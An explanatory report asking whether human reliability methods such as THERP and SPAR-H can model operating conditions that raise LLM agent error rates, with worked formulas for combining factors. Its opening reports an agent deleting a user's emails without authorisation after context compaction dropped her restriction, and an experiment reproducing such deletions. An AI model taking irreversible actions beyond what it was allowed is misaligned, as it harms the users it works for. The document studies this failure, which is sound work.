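# Operating conditions that make language model agents less reliable, and whether human performance shaping factors describe them

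## What are performance shaping factors, and what is an error rate for an AI agent?

A performance shaping factor is a feature of a working situation, such as time pressure or a badly written procedure, that makes errors more or less likely. The term comes from human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people will err in work where errors are dangerous. Analysts start with an error probability for ordinary conditions and adjust it for the conditions at hand. Agents built on large language models now do long office and programming tasks with little supervision, and they too err more often under some conditions than others. To judge whether the human method fits these agents, we first need to define what counts as an error and what counts as a condition.

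Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had for some weeks let an agent called OpenClaw sort a small test inbox. The agent was to suggest what to archive or delete and, in Yue's words, "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Yue moved on to a real inbox, in February 2026, the agent deleted emails without asking, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. In the account that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that the session grew too long for the model, and the software replaced the earlier text with a summary that left out the instruction.

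*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the incident into an experiment. An agent running on the model gpt-oss-120b received the same kind of request with the same restriction, and the software summarised the session once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The next user message, such as "continue", authorised no deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the summary. It deleted emails after the summary in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the restriction. This comparison does not fully isolate the summary's effect, because the message urging the agent on came only after the summary. A better comparison keeps the summary and the mailbox the same and restates the restriction in the user's next message. Restating it cut the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing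 instruction explains more than half of the violations but not all of them.

The same condition hardly affects other errors. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that the task scores of two models with million-token context windows barely moved when the software forced a summary at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. In real programming sessions, though, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. Whether summarising looks harmless would therefore depend on whether a researcher counts finished tasks or broken restrictions.

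### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in a text and produces a continuation, token by token. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. A tool is a function that the model requests in writing and the scaffold, the software around the model, executes. The scaffold then adds the result to the text that the model receives next. In the inbox experiment, the tools listed, read and deleted emails. Each round of reasoning, action and response is a step, and a run is one attempt at a task. Runs can be long; *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* reports that one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averaged 154 turns per problem on a set of programming tasks.

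A model's context is the text it receives when it produces its next output. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the context as holding the user's requests, the model's responses and the results of tool calls, so it grows with every step. Each model has a maximum context size, called the context window. When a session approaches that maximum, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version, a process called compaction. The model no longer receives anything the shorter version omits. Although an agent can reopen an email, it cannot look up an instruction that existed only in the deleted part of the conversation.

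An error rate therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold. Even the wording of the request for a summary can affect it. Wang and colleagues found that, on two of their three sets of test sessions, summaries preserved users' restrictions more often with one wording than with another, by an average of 14.5%.

### Human reliability analysis

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident and assign a probability of failure to each event. They can usually get that probability for a pump from engineering knowledge. The purpose of human reliability analysis is to estimate the probability that a person fails at a task, such as an operator who has to open a valve (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*).

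The field grew out of nuclear weapons work. In 1962 Alan Swain, a human factors engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, presented an early version of the field's first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and colleagues spent the rest of the decade collecting performance data, mostly on the assembly of nuclear weapons. By 1975 he had applied the method to power plants for a federal study of reactor safety. A refined version, published in 1983 after the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, became central to American nuclear regulation. Boring's *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP* describes the method as still widely used sixty years after it first appeared.

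*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes the steps of the analysis. The analyst visits the plant, has operators talk through the task, breaks it into small steps and lists the errors that could occur at each. The analyst then assigns each error a nominal probability, which is the estimate for ordinary conditions. Conditions are ordinary when the plant is running normally with no emergency, the operators are qualified, have at least six months in the post and wear no protective clothing, and the control room is adequately lit and not too loud. The analyst then adjusts the nominal values to suit the actual plant. Very poor labels on the controls raise a probability, and a particularly good system for tagging equipment may lower some.

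Boring puts the usual nominal error rate for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Swain's rule of thumb in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963) is that badly designed equipment can often raise an error rate tenfold or more, while poor training and motivation ordinarily raise it no more than fivefold.

These numbers were based on limited data. Bell and Swain acknowledged that most of the estimates came from tasks outside nuclear plants that only resembled the work inside them, and Swain later told Boring that the tables in the handbook were "not written in stone". The tables that Swain had used in 1963 drew on laboratory experiments, and their compilers had multiplied the experimental error rates by about 0.008 to approximate field conditions. The correction was this large partly because university experimenters often design tasks to produce many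 errors, which lets them use fewer subjects. Designers of AI benchmarks also favour tasks that models fail, so a benchmark error rate may be a poor nominal value for an agent's everyday work.

### Errors per item, per step and per run

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines an error probability as the number of times a particular kind of error occurred divided by the number of times it could have occurred. The opportunities for error are easy to identify when an operator turns a valve. With an agent, an opportunity could be an item (a separately scored piece of the work, such as one email or one test question), a step or a whole run. Suppose an agent works through 500 emails in 20 steps, and in one of those steps it deletes 10 emails that it should have kept. It is correct to say that its error rate was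 2% per item, that its error rate was 5% per step, and that the run as a whole failed.

An agent's error rate per run depends on its error rate per step and the number of steps. If an agent has a 1% error rate per step, and an error at one step doesn't affect the others, its chance of completing two steps without an error is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Over 100 steps, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 154 steps, the average run length for Qwen3-Coder-Next, it would be 21%. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, on systems that are 95% accurate at each step and become "chaotic" over 20 steps. By the same calculation, 36% of those runs would be free of errors.

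The choice of level also changes how large a condition's effect appears. If a condition raises the step error rate from 1% to 2%, the share of 100-step runs with at least one error rises from 63% to 87%. The condition therefore multiplies the error rate by 2 per step but by about 1.4 per run.

Real runs differ from this calculation in two ways. First, errors tend to cluster within runs. Once a summary has dropped the user's restriction, for example, every later step in that run can be affected. For the same step error rate, clustering leaves more runs without errors. If one run in a hundred went wrong at every step and the other 99 were perfect, the step error rate would still be 1%, but 99% of runs would contain no errors. Second, agents can correct their errors. Swain and Guttmann insist on separating an error from its consequences, and an agent that opens the wrong file and then the right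 one has made a step error in a run that may well succeed. So 37% is the share of runs without errors, and the share of successful runs can be higher.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Most evaluations of agents count successes and failures by run. The usual measure is pass@1, the average success rate on a single run, and the run error rate is one minus pass@1. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k repeated runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. It is easily confused with pass@k, an older measure of the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming problems where automatic tests can pick out the good attempt, but it is less suitable when an agent has to handle the same refund correctly every day.

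Raising pass@1 to the k-th power gives pass^k only if the runs are independent and the tasks are equally hard. Runs are not independent if something affects more than one of them, such as a file of notes that the agent keeps between runs or a server fault that hits several at once. Unequal difficulty matters even when the runs are independent. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 30% of the time on another, so that its pass@1 is 60%. Squaring 60% gives 36%. But the agent succeeds twice in a row with probability 81% on the easy task and 9% on the hard one, so the true pass^2 is the average of these, 45%. The ratio of the true value to the estimate grows with k, because the chance of succeeding on every run falls more slowly on the easy task than on the hard one.

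In practice, agents succeed on every repeated run of a task far more often than the power rule predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the 2024 result of GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the model succeeded on 61% of single runs and had a pass^8 of 25%. The power rule would predict about 2%. The difference is larger for current agents. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.31% and a pass^20 of 46.89%, where the power rule would predict 0.002%. Most of its successes were on tasks that it solved nearly every time. Kimi-K3 was less consistent. It solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 17.60%, so on at least three quarters of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

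*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails at random. This distinction matters for the study of operating conditions because a small disturbance could change the outcome on many tasks for an agent like Kimi-K3, and probably on fewer for an agent like GPT-6 Astra.

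### Operating conditions and properties of the task

An operating condition is a feature of the situation that can change while the task stays the same, such as how much text is already in the context, how long the agent has, or how clearly the user has worded the request. Difficulty is a property of the task, so replacing a bug with a harder one changes the task. The human methods do not separate the two. Swain and Guttmann's handbook lists complexity, memory demands and calculation among the shaping factors, alongside working hours and the quality of the working environment. This matters little to an analyst who needs a forecast for one job in one plant, but it can seriously mislead a researcher who wants to know how much harm a condition does.

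Long contexts can have a higher run error rate than short ones even when context length has no effect on errors. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of its runs on easy tasks and 40% of its runs on hard ones, whatever the context length. Hard tasks take more steps, so they fill more of the context. If 90% of short-context runs are easy tasks and 90% of long-context runs are hard ones, the run error rate will be 8.5% for short contexts and 36.5% for long ones. Dividing one by the other would wrongly suggest that long contexts increase errors fourfold.

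The remedy is to run the same tasks again and change only the condition. Rabanser and colleagues run every task under normal conditions, then repeat it with failing tools or reworded instructions. Yue's two inboxes don't allow this comparison, because the real inbox had more emails to judge as well as a longer context. Even in a careful experiment, some features are hard to assign to either the task or the condition. The number of steps in a run, for example, depends partly on the task and partly on the tools that the scaffold provides.

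Once an experiment has isolated a condition, researchers must decide how to express its effect. Some of the later methods for human reliability use a fixed number for each factor. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes one that starts from predefined nominal error rates and applies a multiplier for each shaping factor. The form of the adjustment has needed defending even for people, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the form used in a newer method. For agents, the question is whether such a table of numbers could exist, with a fixed multiplier for each operating condition that is the same for easy and hard tasks and the same whether the condition occurs alone or with others.

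## How do human reliability methods combine working conditions, and were the formulas tested?

An analyst who has a multiplier for each working condition also needs a rule for combining the multipliers when several conditions are bad at once, as when an operator is short of time and has only a confusing procedure to follow. Most methods of human reliability analysis multiply them together. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the best-known methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), drawing on interviews with their developers. It found that the field multiplies largely because THERP did, and that the few papers that compare multiplying with adding seem to favour adding. For the same three conditions, one rule can give a 100% chance of failure and another 15%.

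### From THERP to SPAR-H

THERP's own tables are subtler than the rule that later methods took from them. Boring and Blackman explain that the handbook lists the effect of stress separately for skilled operators and novices. The two groups do not differ at very low stress, but at high stress the multiplier for actions reaches 5 for skilled operators and 10 for novices. The effect of stress therefore depends on experience, which statisticians call an interaction.

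SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis, came out in 1995 as a quicker alternative to THERP, which takes considerable training and time. Its developers replaced THERP's long list of tasks with two, diagnosis and action. They set the nominal error probability for diagnosis at 0.01, THERP's median estimate for a control room diagnosis within 30 minutes. They set it at 0.001 for action, the 1975 reactor study's estimate for activating a switch by mistake. They then looked in THERP's tables for entries that resembled each level of each shaping factor. They used the entries for skilled operators and novices under stress to make a separate factor for experience and training, but its multipliers are the same whether the operator is stressed or calm, so SPAR-H lost the interaction between experience and stress.

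Some of the multipliers matched THERP only loosely. The 1995 version multiplied the error probability by 10 when procedures were missing, although the corresponding THERP entry suggests only a doubling. THERP had no usable entry for an operator who is unfit for duty, so the developers chose a deliberately high multiplier of 25. They gave poor teamwork a multiplier of 10 because they judged it about as harmful as poor training or missing procedures. The 1995 version also had a few multipliers below 1 for better-than-ordinary conditions, such as 0.5 for experienced and well-trained operators. In 1999 the developers added more levels for such conditions, with multipliers based on expert judgment.

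The 2005 version has eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst picks a level for each and multiplies:

P = P₀ × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₈

Here P₀ is the nominal error probability and each M is a multiplier, equal to 1 when the condition is ordinary. Suppose a crew must diagnose a fault with barely adequate time, under high stress and with a poor procedure. The 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, gives these conditions multipliers of 10, 2 and 5, whose product is 100. With P₀ = 0.01, the result is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, so the formula predicts that the crew will certainly fail. One more adverse condition would push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

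The manual therefore has analysts use a different formula when three or more factors are adverse. With M for the product of all the multipliers, it is:

P = P₀M / (P₀(M − 1) + 1)

For the crew above, this gives 1 / 1.99, or about 0.50. The result can never exceed 1, because the formula in effect multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. But switching between the two formulas can nearly cancel the effect of an added factor. If the crew is calm, only two factors are adverse, so the adjustment does not apply and the estimate is 0.01 × 50 = 0.50. Adding high stress brings in the adjustment, and the estimate stays at about 0.50, even though the manual rates high stress as doubling the error probability.

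### Summing the weights

NRC staff chose another rule for a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment), which has 20 factors in two groups. Three of the factors determine a base probability: scenario familiarity, task complexity, and the availability and reliability of information. If more than one of these three is adverse, the analyst combines their probabilities as if each factor were an independent way to fail. For example, base probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

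The other 17 factors modify the base probability. Each has a weight W, which works like a SPAR-H multiplier when the factor is the only adverse one. When there are several, the analyst adds up the amounts by which the weights exceed 1:

P = P_base × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …] / R

R is a recovery factor that lowers the estimate when operators have a chance to notice and correct the error. If R is 1 and the base probability is 0.01, weights of 10, 2 and 5 give 0.01 × (1 + 9 + 1 + 4) = 0.15. This result illustrates only the effect of changing the rule, because a full IDHEAS-ECA analysis of the crew would use the method's own weights and treat a shortage of time separately.

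Simple algebra explains the gap. If one condition raises the error probability by a factor of 1 + a and another by a factor of 1 + b, multiplying the factors gives 1 + a + b + ab, while adding the increases gives 1 + a + b. The term ab is small when the factors are weak. For example, multipliers of 1.2 and 1.3 combine to 1.56 by multiplication and 1.5 by addition. For multipliers of 10 and 5, the results are 50 and 14. The two rules are therefore hard to distinguish in experiments with mild conditions, and ethical limits keep most experiments on people mild.

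Summing does not keep the result below 1 either. Baweja and colleagues tested 3,671 scenarios for each of the method's five types of failure, using the three most severe modifiers for each type and a range of base probabilities. The "probability" exceeded 1 in 2% of scenarios for failures of coordination between teams, 20% for detection, 28% for execution, 80% for decision making and 86% for understanding. The body of their report gives the range of these percentages as about 1% to nearly 50%, which does not match the table in its appendix. The largest "probability" was almost 48. The scenarios are extreme by design, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Because of this problem, the reviewers still recommended passing the results through an S-shaped curve that levels off below 1.

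### HEART, CREAM and SLIM

Three European methods give the analyst's judgment more room. In HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, the analyst chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability, and then picks from 38 error producing conditions with multipliers between 1.02 and 17. A condition is rarely present in full, so the analyst also estimates what proportion of its effect applies. The assessed effect of one condition is:

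(M − 1) × proportion + 1

A multiplier of 17 at a proportion of 0.3 becomes (17 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 = 5.8. The analyst multiplies the nominal probability by the assessed effects of all the conditions. The proportions can matter as much as the multipliers. At a proportion of 0.5, the crew's multipliers of 10, 2 and 5 would become 5.5, 1.5 and 3, and their product would be about 25 instead of 100. A later adaptation for the nuclear industry, the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), uses the same formula but has only 18 conditions.

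CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, was the only method in the review whose rules let one condition alter the rating of another. The analyst rates each of nine conditions as improving performance, reducing it or making no difference. The rating for working conditions, for example, depends on those for organisation, equipment, available time, time of day and training. If four of these five reduce performance, the analyst should rate working conditions as reducing it too. The analyst then counts the conditions with each rating to assign the person to one of four control modes. People plan ahead in the strategic mode, follow known procedures in the tactical mode, respond to whatever stands out in the opportunistic mode, and choose actions almost at random in the scrambled mode. Each mode has its own adjustment to the error probability. A more detailed version assigns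 weights to the conditions, multiplies the weights and caps the result at 1.

The mode depends on the whole set of conditions, so one more bad condition can either leave the estimate unchanged or move the person into a worse mode. A fixed multiplier cannot reproduce this.

SLIM, the Success Likelihood Index Methodology, looks like the opposite of the multiplicative methods. A panel of experts rates a task on each factor and gives each factor a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted sum of the ratings is the task's success likelihood index, and the analyst converts it into an error probability with:

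log P = a × index + b

Two tasks with known error probabilities fix the constants a and b, which convert the weighted sum into the logarithm of the error probability. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the underlying number, so SLIM multiplies the effects of its modifiers on probability, as SPAR-H does, although Baweja and colleagues class it as additive because of the weighted sum. Suppose a task with an index of 8 has an error probability of 0.001 and a task with an index of 4 has one of 0.1. Then a is −0.5 and b is 1 (with logarithms to base 10). If the rating for procedures falls by 5 points and its weight is 0.4, the index falls by 2 and the error probability rises tenfold, whatever the other ratings are. IDHEAS-ECA is therefore the only method here that adds the effects of its modifiers on probability.

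### Why the developers multiplied

Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight of the nine developers and researchers they approached. Most said there was no strong mathematical reason for their formula and that they had followed the field's tradition. One interviewee said SPAR-H's developers kept both THERP's error rates and its way of combining factors. HEART's developer tried percentages first, but switched to multiplication because it was simple and people found percentages hard to understand.

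Several interviewees also cared little about the exact result. They wanted to know whether a job needed redesigning, and they took a "probability" above 1 to mean that it did. Multiplying also gives higher estimates than adding, which suits a safety analyst who would rather overestimate a risk than miss it. These are good reasons for engineers to use a formula, but they are not reasons to expect it to predict how often people will fail.

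When the interviewees cited evidence, they contradicted each other and sometimes their own methods. HEART's developer defended treating the conditions as independent by saying that nobody had shown that several conditions together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. Yet HEART's formula always predicts more than the sum, because of the extra term ab. NARA's developer had seen data in which several factors together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. SLIM's developer had compared several models and found that complicated ones predicted no better than a simple weighted sum.

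Other answers described effects that neither rule can represent. Several interviewees said that an operator who doesn't have enough time to do a task will fail, whatever the other conditions are. SPAR-H has a special rule that sets the error probability to 1 in this case. HEART's developer mentioned evidence that noise can cancel some of the effect of sleep loss. If noise raises the error rate of rested people and lowers that of tired people, no single multiplier for noise can be right for both.

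An earlier IDHEAS method used no formula. Expert panels considered each combination of conditions as a whole and estimated its error probability directly. This allows for any interaction between conditions, but the number of estimates grows quickly as factors are added. Eight factors with three levels each have 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations.

### Studies of people under combined conditions

The case for adding the effects of working conditions comes from research outside the field of human reliability. Baweja and colleagues cite two reviews of experiments, one by Liu and Liu from 2020 and one by Xing, Chang and Siu from 2015, and a handful of older papers. One of the older papers, Hancock and Pierce's 1985 review, covered the combined effects of heat and noise on performance. Baweja and colleagues describe the older results as somewhat mixed but generally additive, with combined effects very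 rarely larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

The NRC summarized the evidence more confidently than Baweja and colleagues did. In the memo that accompanied the report, Araguas (2024, *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-04*) wrote that the older methods follow a legacy practice without a sound technical basis, while a few meta-studies and data analyses support IDHEAS-ECA. Baweja and colleagues concluded that there was no definitive answer and asked for more experiments. The evaluation was also not fully independent of IDHEAS-ECA. Araguas directed the division that had developed it, and Chang, one of the method's developers, co-authored the 2015 review and managed the project for the NRC.

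A larger problem is that the experiments did not always measure how working conditions affect error rates. One of the cited papers, by Mount and colleagues, used personnel from a US Army training department and found in two studies that ability and conscientiousness did not interact in predicting job performance. Those are personal traits, not working conditions, and job performance is not an error rate. Error rates are scarce even in the literature on operators at work. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, collected the evidence behind IDHEAS-ECA and found numerous experiments on how automation affects people. Most recorded task-specific performance indicators or participants' own ratings of workload and trust, and few counted errors.

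Effects that add up on a performance score need not add up as error probabilities. Suppose that operators must respond to an alarm within 10 seconds, and that their response times follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 2. They are too late 2.3% of the time. Heat and noise each slow them by 1 second, and either one alone raises the error rate to 6.7%. Together they slow the operators by 2 seconds, so their effects on response time are additive, but the error rate rises to 15.9%. Adding the two increases in the error rate would have predicted 11.1%, and multiplying the two ratios would have predicted 19.6%. An experimenter who measured response times would correctly report that heat and noise add, but that result would not justify adding weights in a formula for error probabilities.

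The data collection does contain one set of error probability estimates in which two conditions were varied together. A group of experts considered nine actions that operators carry out at control stations outside the main control room, and estimated the error probability for three levels of panel design and three levels of centralisation. Centralisation means how far the operator can do the task at one or two panels instead of many. With both conditions at their best, the estimate was 0.040. Poor panel design alone raised it to 0.115, and poor centralisation alone raised it to 0.264. The table compares what each rule predicts from the single effects with the experts' estimates for the four cases in which both conditions were worse than their best level.

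| Panel design | Centralisation | Experts' estimate | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | 0.129 | 0.130 | 0.106 |
| Low | Medium | 0.284 | 0.239 | 0.159 |
| Medium | Low | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.286 |
| Low | Low | 0.862 | 0.751 | 0.339 |

Multiplying comes closer than adding to the panel's estimates in all four cases, though in three of them the product is still too low. The evidence that Xing and colleagues gave for an additive method therefore includes estimates that fit multiplication better. However, these estimates are judgments, not observed errors. The panel made them around 1990, when analysts had been multiplying for years, so they may reflect that convention more than how operators behave.

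The human evidence therefore does not settle which rule is right. Neither side has many experiments that varied several conditions together, counted errors and covered both strong and weak effects. One interviewee suggested a series of experiments with three factors at a time. Baweja and colleagues took up the idea and noted that the literature contained no such systematic series.

### Factors that occur together and factors that interact

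Part of the confusion comes from the word "independent". Baweja and colleagues reason that an analyst should add the factors' effects if the factors are independent, and that multiplying may be appropriate if they are not. This merges the question of whether factors tend to occur together or cause each other, as time pressure causes stress, with the separate question of whether one factor's effect on errors depends on the level of another.

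Whether two working conditions tend to occur together does not determine whether an analyst should add or multiply their effects. Night shifts and fatigue usually occur together, yet each might add a fixed amount to the error probability. Conversely, if an experimenter uses separate coin tosses to decide who works in heat and who works in noise, the two conditions are independent, but the experiment could still show that noise harms only people who are hot.

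Most empirical work on "dependence" between factors concerns the first question. *Performance Shaping Factor Dependency Assessment* examines aviation accident reports using a list of 14 factors, five of which significantly influenced crew error. In 16 combinations, one factor acted partly through another, and in eight of these the indirect part exceeded 20%, the study's threshold for counting it. This helps trace causes, but accident reports leave out uneventful flights, so they cannot show how often crews err under each combination of factors.

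Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* comes closer to answering the second question. Groth used factor analysis to find "error contexts", which are combinations of factors that raise the error probability by more than the factors would acting alone. But factor analysis only groups variables that vary together. To confirm that a group has this extra effect, a researcher still has to compare error rates when all of its factors are present with error rates when only some are.

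### Counting the same effect twice

When factors overlap, both rules can count the same harm more than once. Suppose time pressure triples the error rate solely by making people stressed. A study of time pressure will find a multiplier of 3, and a study of stress may find the same. The true multiplier for a rushed, stressed operator is still 3, but multiplying the two gives 9 and summing the weights gives 5.

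The history of SPAR-H shows how much the result can depend on how conditions are divided into factors. In 1995, a single factor covered complexity, stress, workload and available time. Its highest multiplier was 5, except when time was so short that failure was certain. In 1999 the developers split it into three factors: available time, stress and complexity. Under the 2005 manual, barely adequate time has a multiplier of 10, and extreme stress and high complexity have multipliers of 5 each. Together they can multiply the nominal probability by 250 before the adjustment. The developers changed the definitions of the levels at the same time, so 5 and 250 are not strictly comparable, but part of the increase may come from counting one difficult situation three times.

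Overlap can also come from the data. Xing and colleagues found that poor displays and controls multiplied the rate of errors in carrying out actions by 1.1 to 15. They noted that the high values often came from tasks that people had performed only a few times, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the effect. An analyst who applies one of these high values for a poor interface and also adjusts for unfamiliarity could count part of the unfamiliarity twice.

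The methods handle overlap between factors differently. A SLIM analyst checks whether the ratings for two factors are too highly correlated and, if they are, asks the experts to replace the two factors with a single scale. This removes the duplicate, but only if there are enough tasks to reveal the correlation. In CREAM, several bad ratings can turn a neutral rating for a linked condition into another bad one. This makes sense if bad organisation produces bad working conditions, but it adds to the number of bad ratings instead of correcting for the overlap.

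The summary of *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* presents the adjustment for several adverse factors as a way to reduce double counting. The adjustment lowers the estimated error probability, but its only inputs are the nominal probability and the product of the multipliers, so it makes the same correction for three unrelated factors as for three names for one problem. The correction is also smallest where errors are rare. For an action with a nominal probability of 0.001 and a product of 100, the estimate is 0.1 without the adjustment and 0.091 with it, even if the factors overlap completely.

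### Dependence between successive errors

Reliability analysts also use "dependence" to mean that one error makes the next more likely. An operator who misreads a gauge may take the wrong action because of it, and a colleague who trusts the reading may not catch the mistake. If two people each have a 1% chance of missing a fault, and their errors are unrelated, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. When one error makes the other more likely, multiplying the separate probabilities like this greatly underestimates how often both people fail.

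Swain and Guttmann's handbook handles this with five levels of dependence: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. The analyst chooses a level by judging how closely the two tasks are connected, for example whether the same person does both and how soon one follows the other. If N is the error probability of the second task on its own, its probability after an error on the first is:

- zero dependence: N
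- low dependence: (1 + 19N) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) / 7
- high dependence: (1 + N) / 2
- complete dependence: 1

Each of the three middle formulas combines certain error with the task's usual error probability. Under low dependence, for instance, the first error makes the second certain in one case out of 20, and in the other 19 the second task has its usual error probability. If two people each have a 1% error rate, high dependence raises the second person's error probability to 50.5% once the first has erred. Overall, both miss the fault about once in 200 cases, instead of once in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

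The method that founded the multiplicative tradition thus does not use a fixed multiplier for successive errors. Low dependence raises an error probability of 0.001 to 0.051, about 51 times as high, but raises a probability of 0.1 only to 0.145. The proportional increase is largest for the steps that people usually get right.

The fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, like the multipliers, came from judgment. One researcher whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed called nearly all current treatments of dependence between errors ad hoc. The researcher thought modelling how factors depend on each other, and how they link one error to the next, would improve the field's estimates more than anything else. A bad condition that lasts through a whole task also makes errors cluster, so an analyst who multiplies each step's probability by the right number but treats the steps as independent will still get the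 probability of two steps both failing wrong.

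## What does it mean for factors to multiply when errors are common?

A multiplier can act on the probability of an error, its odds (the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error) or its hazard (the chance of failing in the next step, given no failure so far). The choice seldom matters in human reliability analysis, which mostly deals with rare errors. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives 0.0001 to 0.1 as the expected range of typical error probabilities for operators responding to an accident. Near 0.001, SPAR-H's nominal value for actions, doubling the probability, the odds or the hazard gives almost the same answer.

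Agents err much more often in tests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed in about 42% of its single runs on business tasks. Doubling that error probability gives 84%, doubling the hazard gives 66%, and doubling the odds gives 59%. A table of multipliers for agents would therefore be ambiguous unless it specified which of these scales they apply to.

### Four rules for combining conditions

Let P₀ be the error probability under ordinary conditions, M a multiplier and D a fixed number of percentage points. The error probability P under an adverse condition is then:

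- probability rule: P = P₀M
- odds rule: P = P₀M / (1 + P₀(M − 1))
- hazard rule: P = 1 − (1 − P₀)^M
- additive rule: P = P₀ + D

When several conditions are adverse, M is the product of their multipliers and D is the sum of their increases. Only the odds and hazard rules always keep P at or below 1.

The hazard rule suits runs in which a single error at any step causes failure. Doubling a small hazard has nearly the same effect as doubling the number of steps, which squares the chance of success. Over 100 steps, raising the hazard from 1% to 2% per step lowers the chance of success from 36.6% to 13.3%. Keeping the hazard at 1% and doubling the run to 200 steps lowers it to 13.4%.

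The odds rule takes three steps. The analyst converts the probability to odds, multiplies, and converts back:

1. The odds under ordinary conditions are P₀ / (1 − P₀).
2. Multiplying by M gives P₀M / (1 − P₀).
3. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x / (1 + x), so P = P₀M / (1 − P₀ + P₀M) = P₀M / (P₀(M − 1) + 1).

The last expression is the adjustment that SPAR-H uses to keep its results below 1. The same algebra appears in medical statistics, where Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) show in *Making apples from oranges* that a treatment that multiplies the odds by 10 turns a probability x into 10x / (1 + 9x).

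Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(P / (1 − P)) = log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) + log M₁ + log M₂ + … + log M₈

This is a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, without interaction terms. Researchers normally estimate the coefficients of such a regression from data, but SPAR-H's developers did not.

SPAR-H uses the same multipliers in both of its formulas, so a multiplier of 5 sometimes applies to the probability and sometimes to the odds. The 2005 manual uses the odds formula when three or more factors are adverse. In the 2011 guidance, Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to multiply the probability unless the result would exceed 1. Under that rule, for a diagnosis with a nominal error probability of 0.01, a combined multiplier of 99 gives 0.99, but a multiplier of 101 triggers the odds formula and gives about 0.50, so slightly worse conditions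 halve the estimate. Analysts whose estimates rarely approach 1 may never notice this drop, but anyone who applied the method to agents would run into it often.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose an agent fails in 10% of its runs under ordinary conditions, in 20% under condition A and in 30% under condition B. Each rule fits these three rates exactly, using its own measure of the two effects, but the rules give different failure rates for A and B together. The last column repeats the calculation for an agent whose three rates are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%.

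| Rule | Effect of A at 10% baseline | Effect of B at 10% baseline | Both, 10% baseline | Both, 0.1% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities multiply | × 2 | × 3 | 60% | 0.600% |
| Hazards multiply | × 2.12 | × 3.39 | 53% | 0.599% |
| Odds multiply | × 2.25 | × 3.86 | 49% | 0.599% |
| Probabilities add | + 10 points | + 20 points | 40% | 0.400% |

At the low baseline, the three multiplicative rules agree to within about a thousandth of a percentage point, because the probability of no error is close to 1 and dividing by it changes almost nothing. Adding instead of multiplying still gives a different answer, however rare the errors are.

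Now suppose that the first agent fails in 50% of its runs when both conditions are present. That is more than the 40% expected from adding probabilities, which suggests that A and B make each other worse, but less than the 60% expected from multiplying them, which suggests that A and B weaken each other. The combined effect is slightly weaker than predicted on the hazard scale and almost exactly as predicted on the odds scale.

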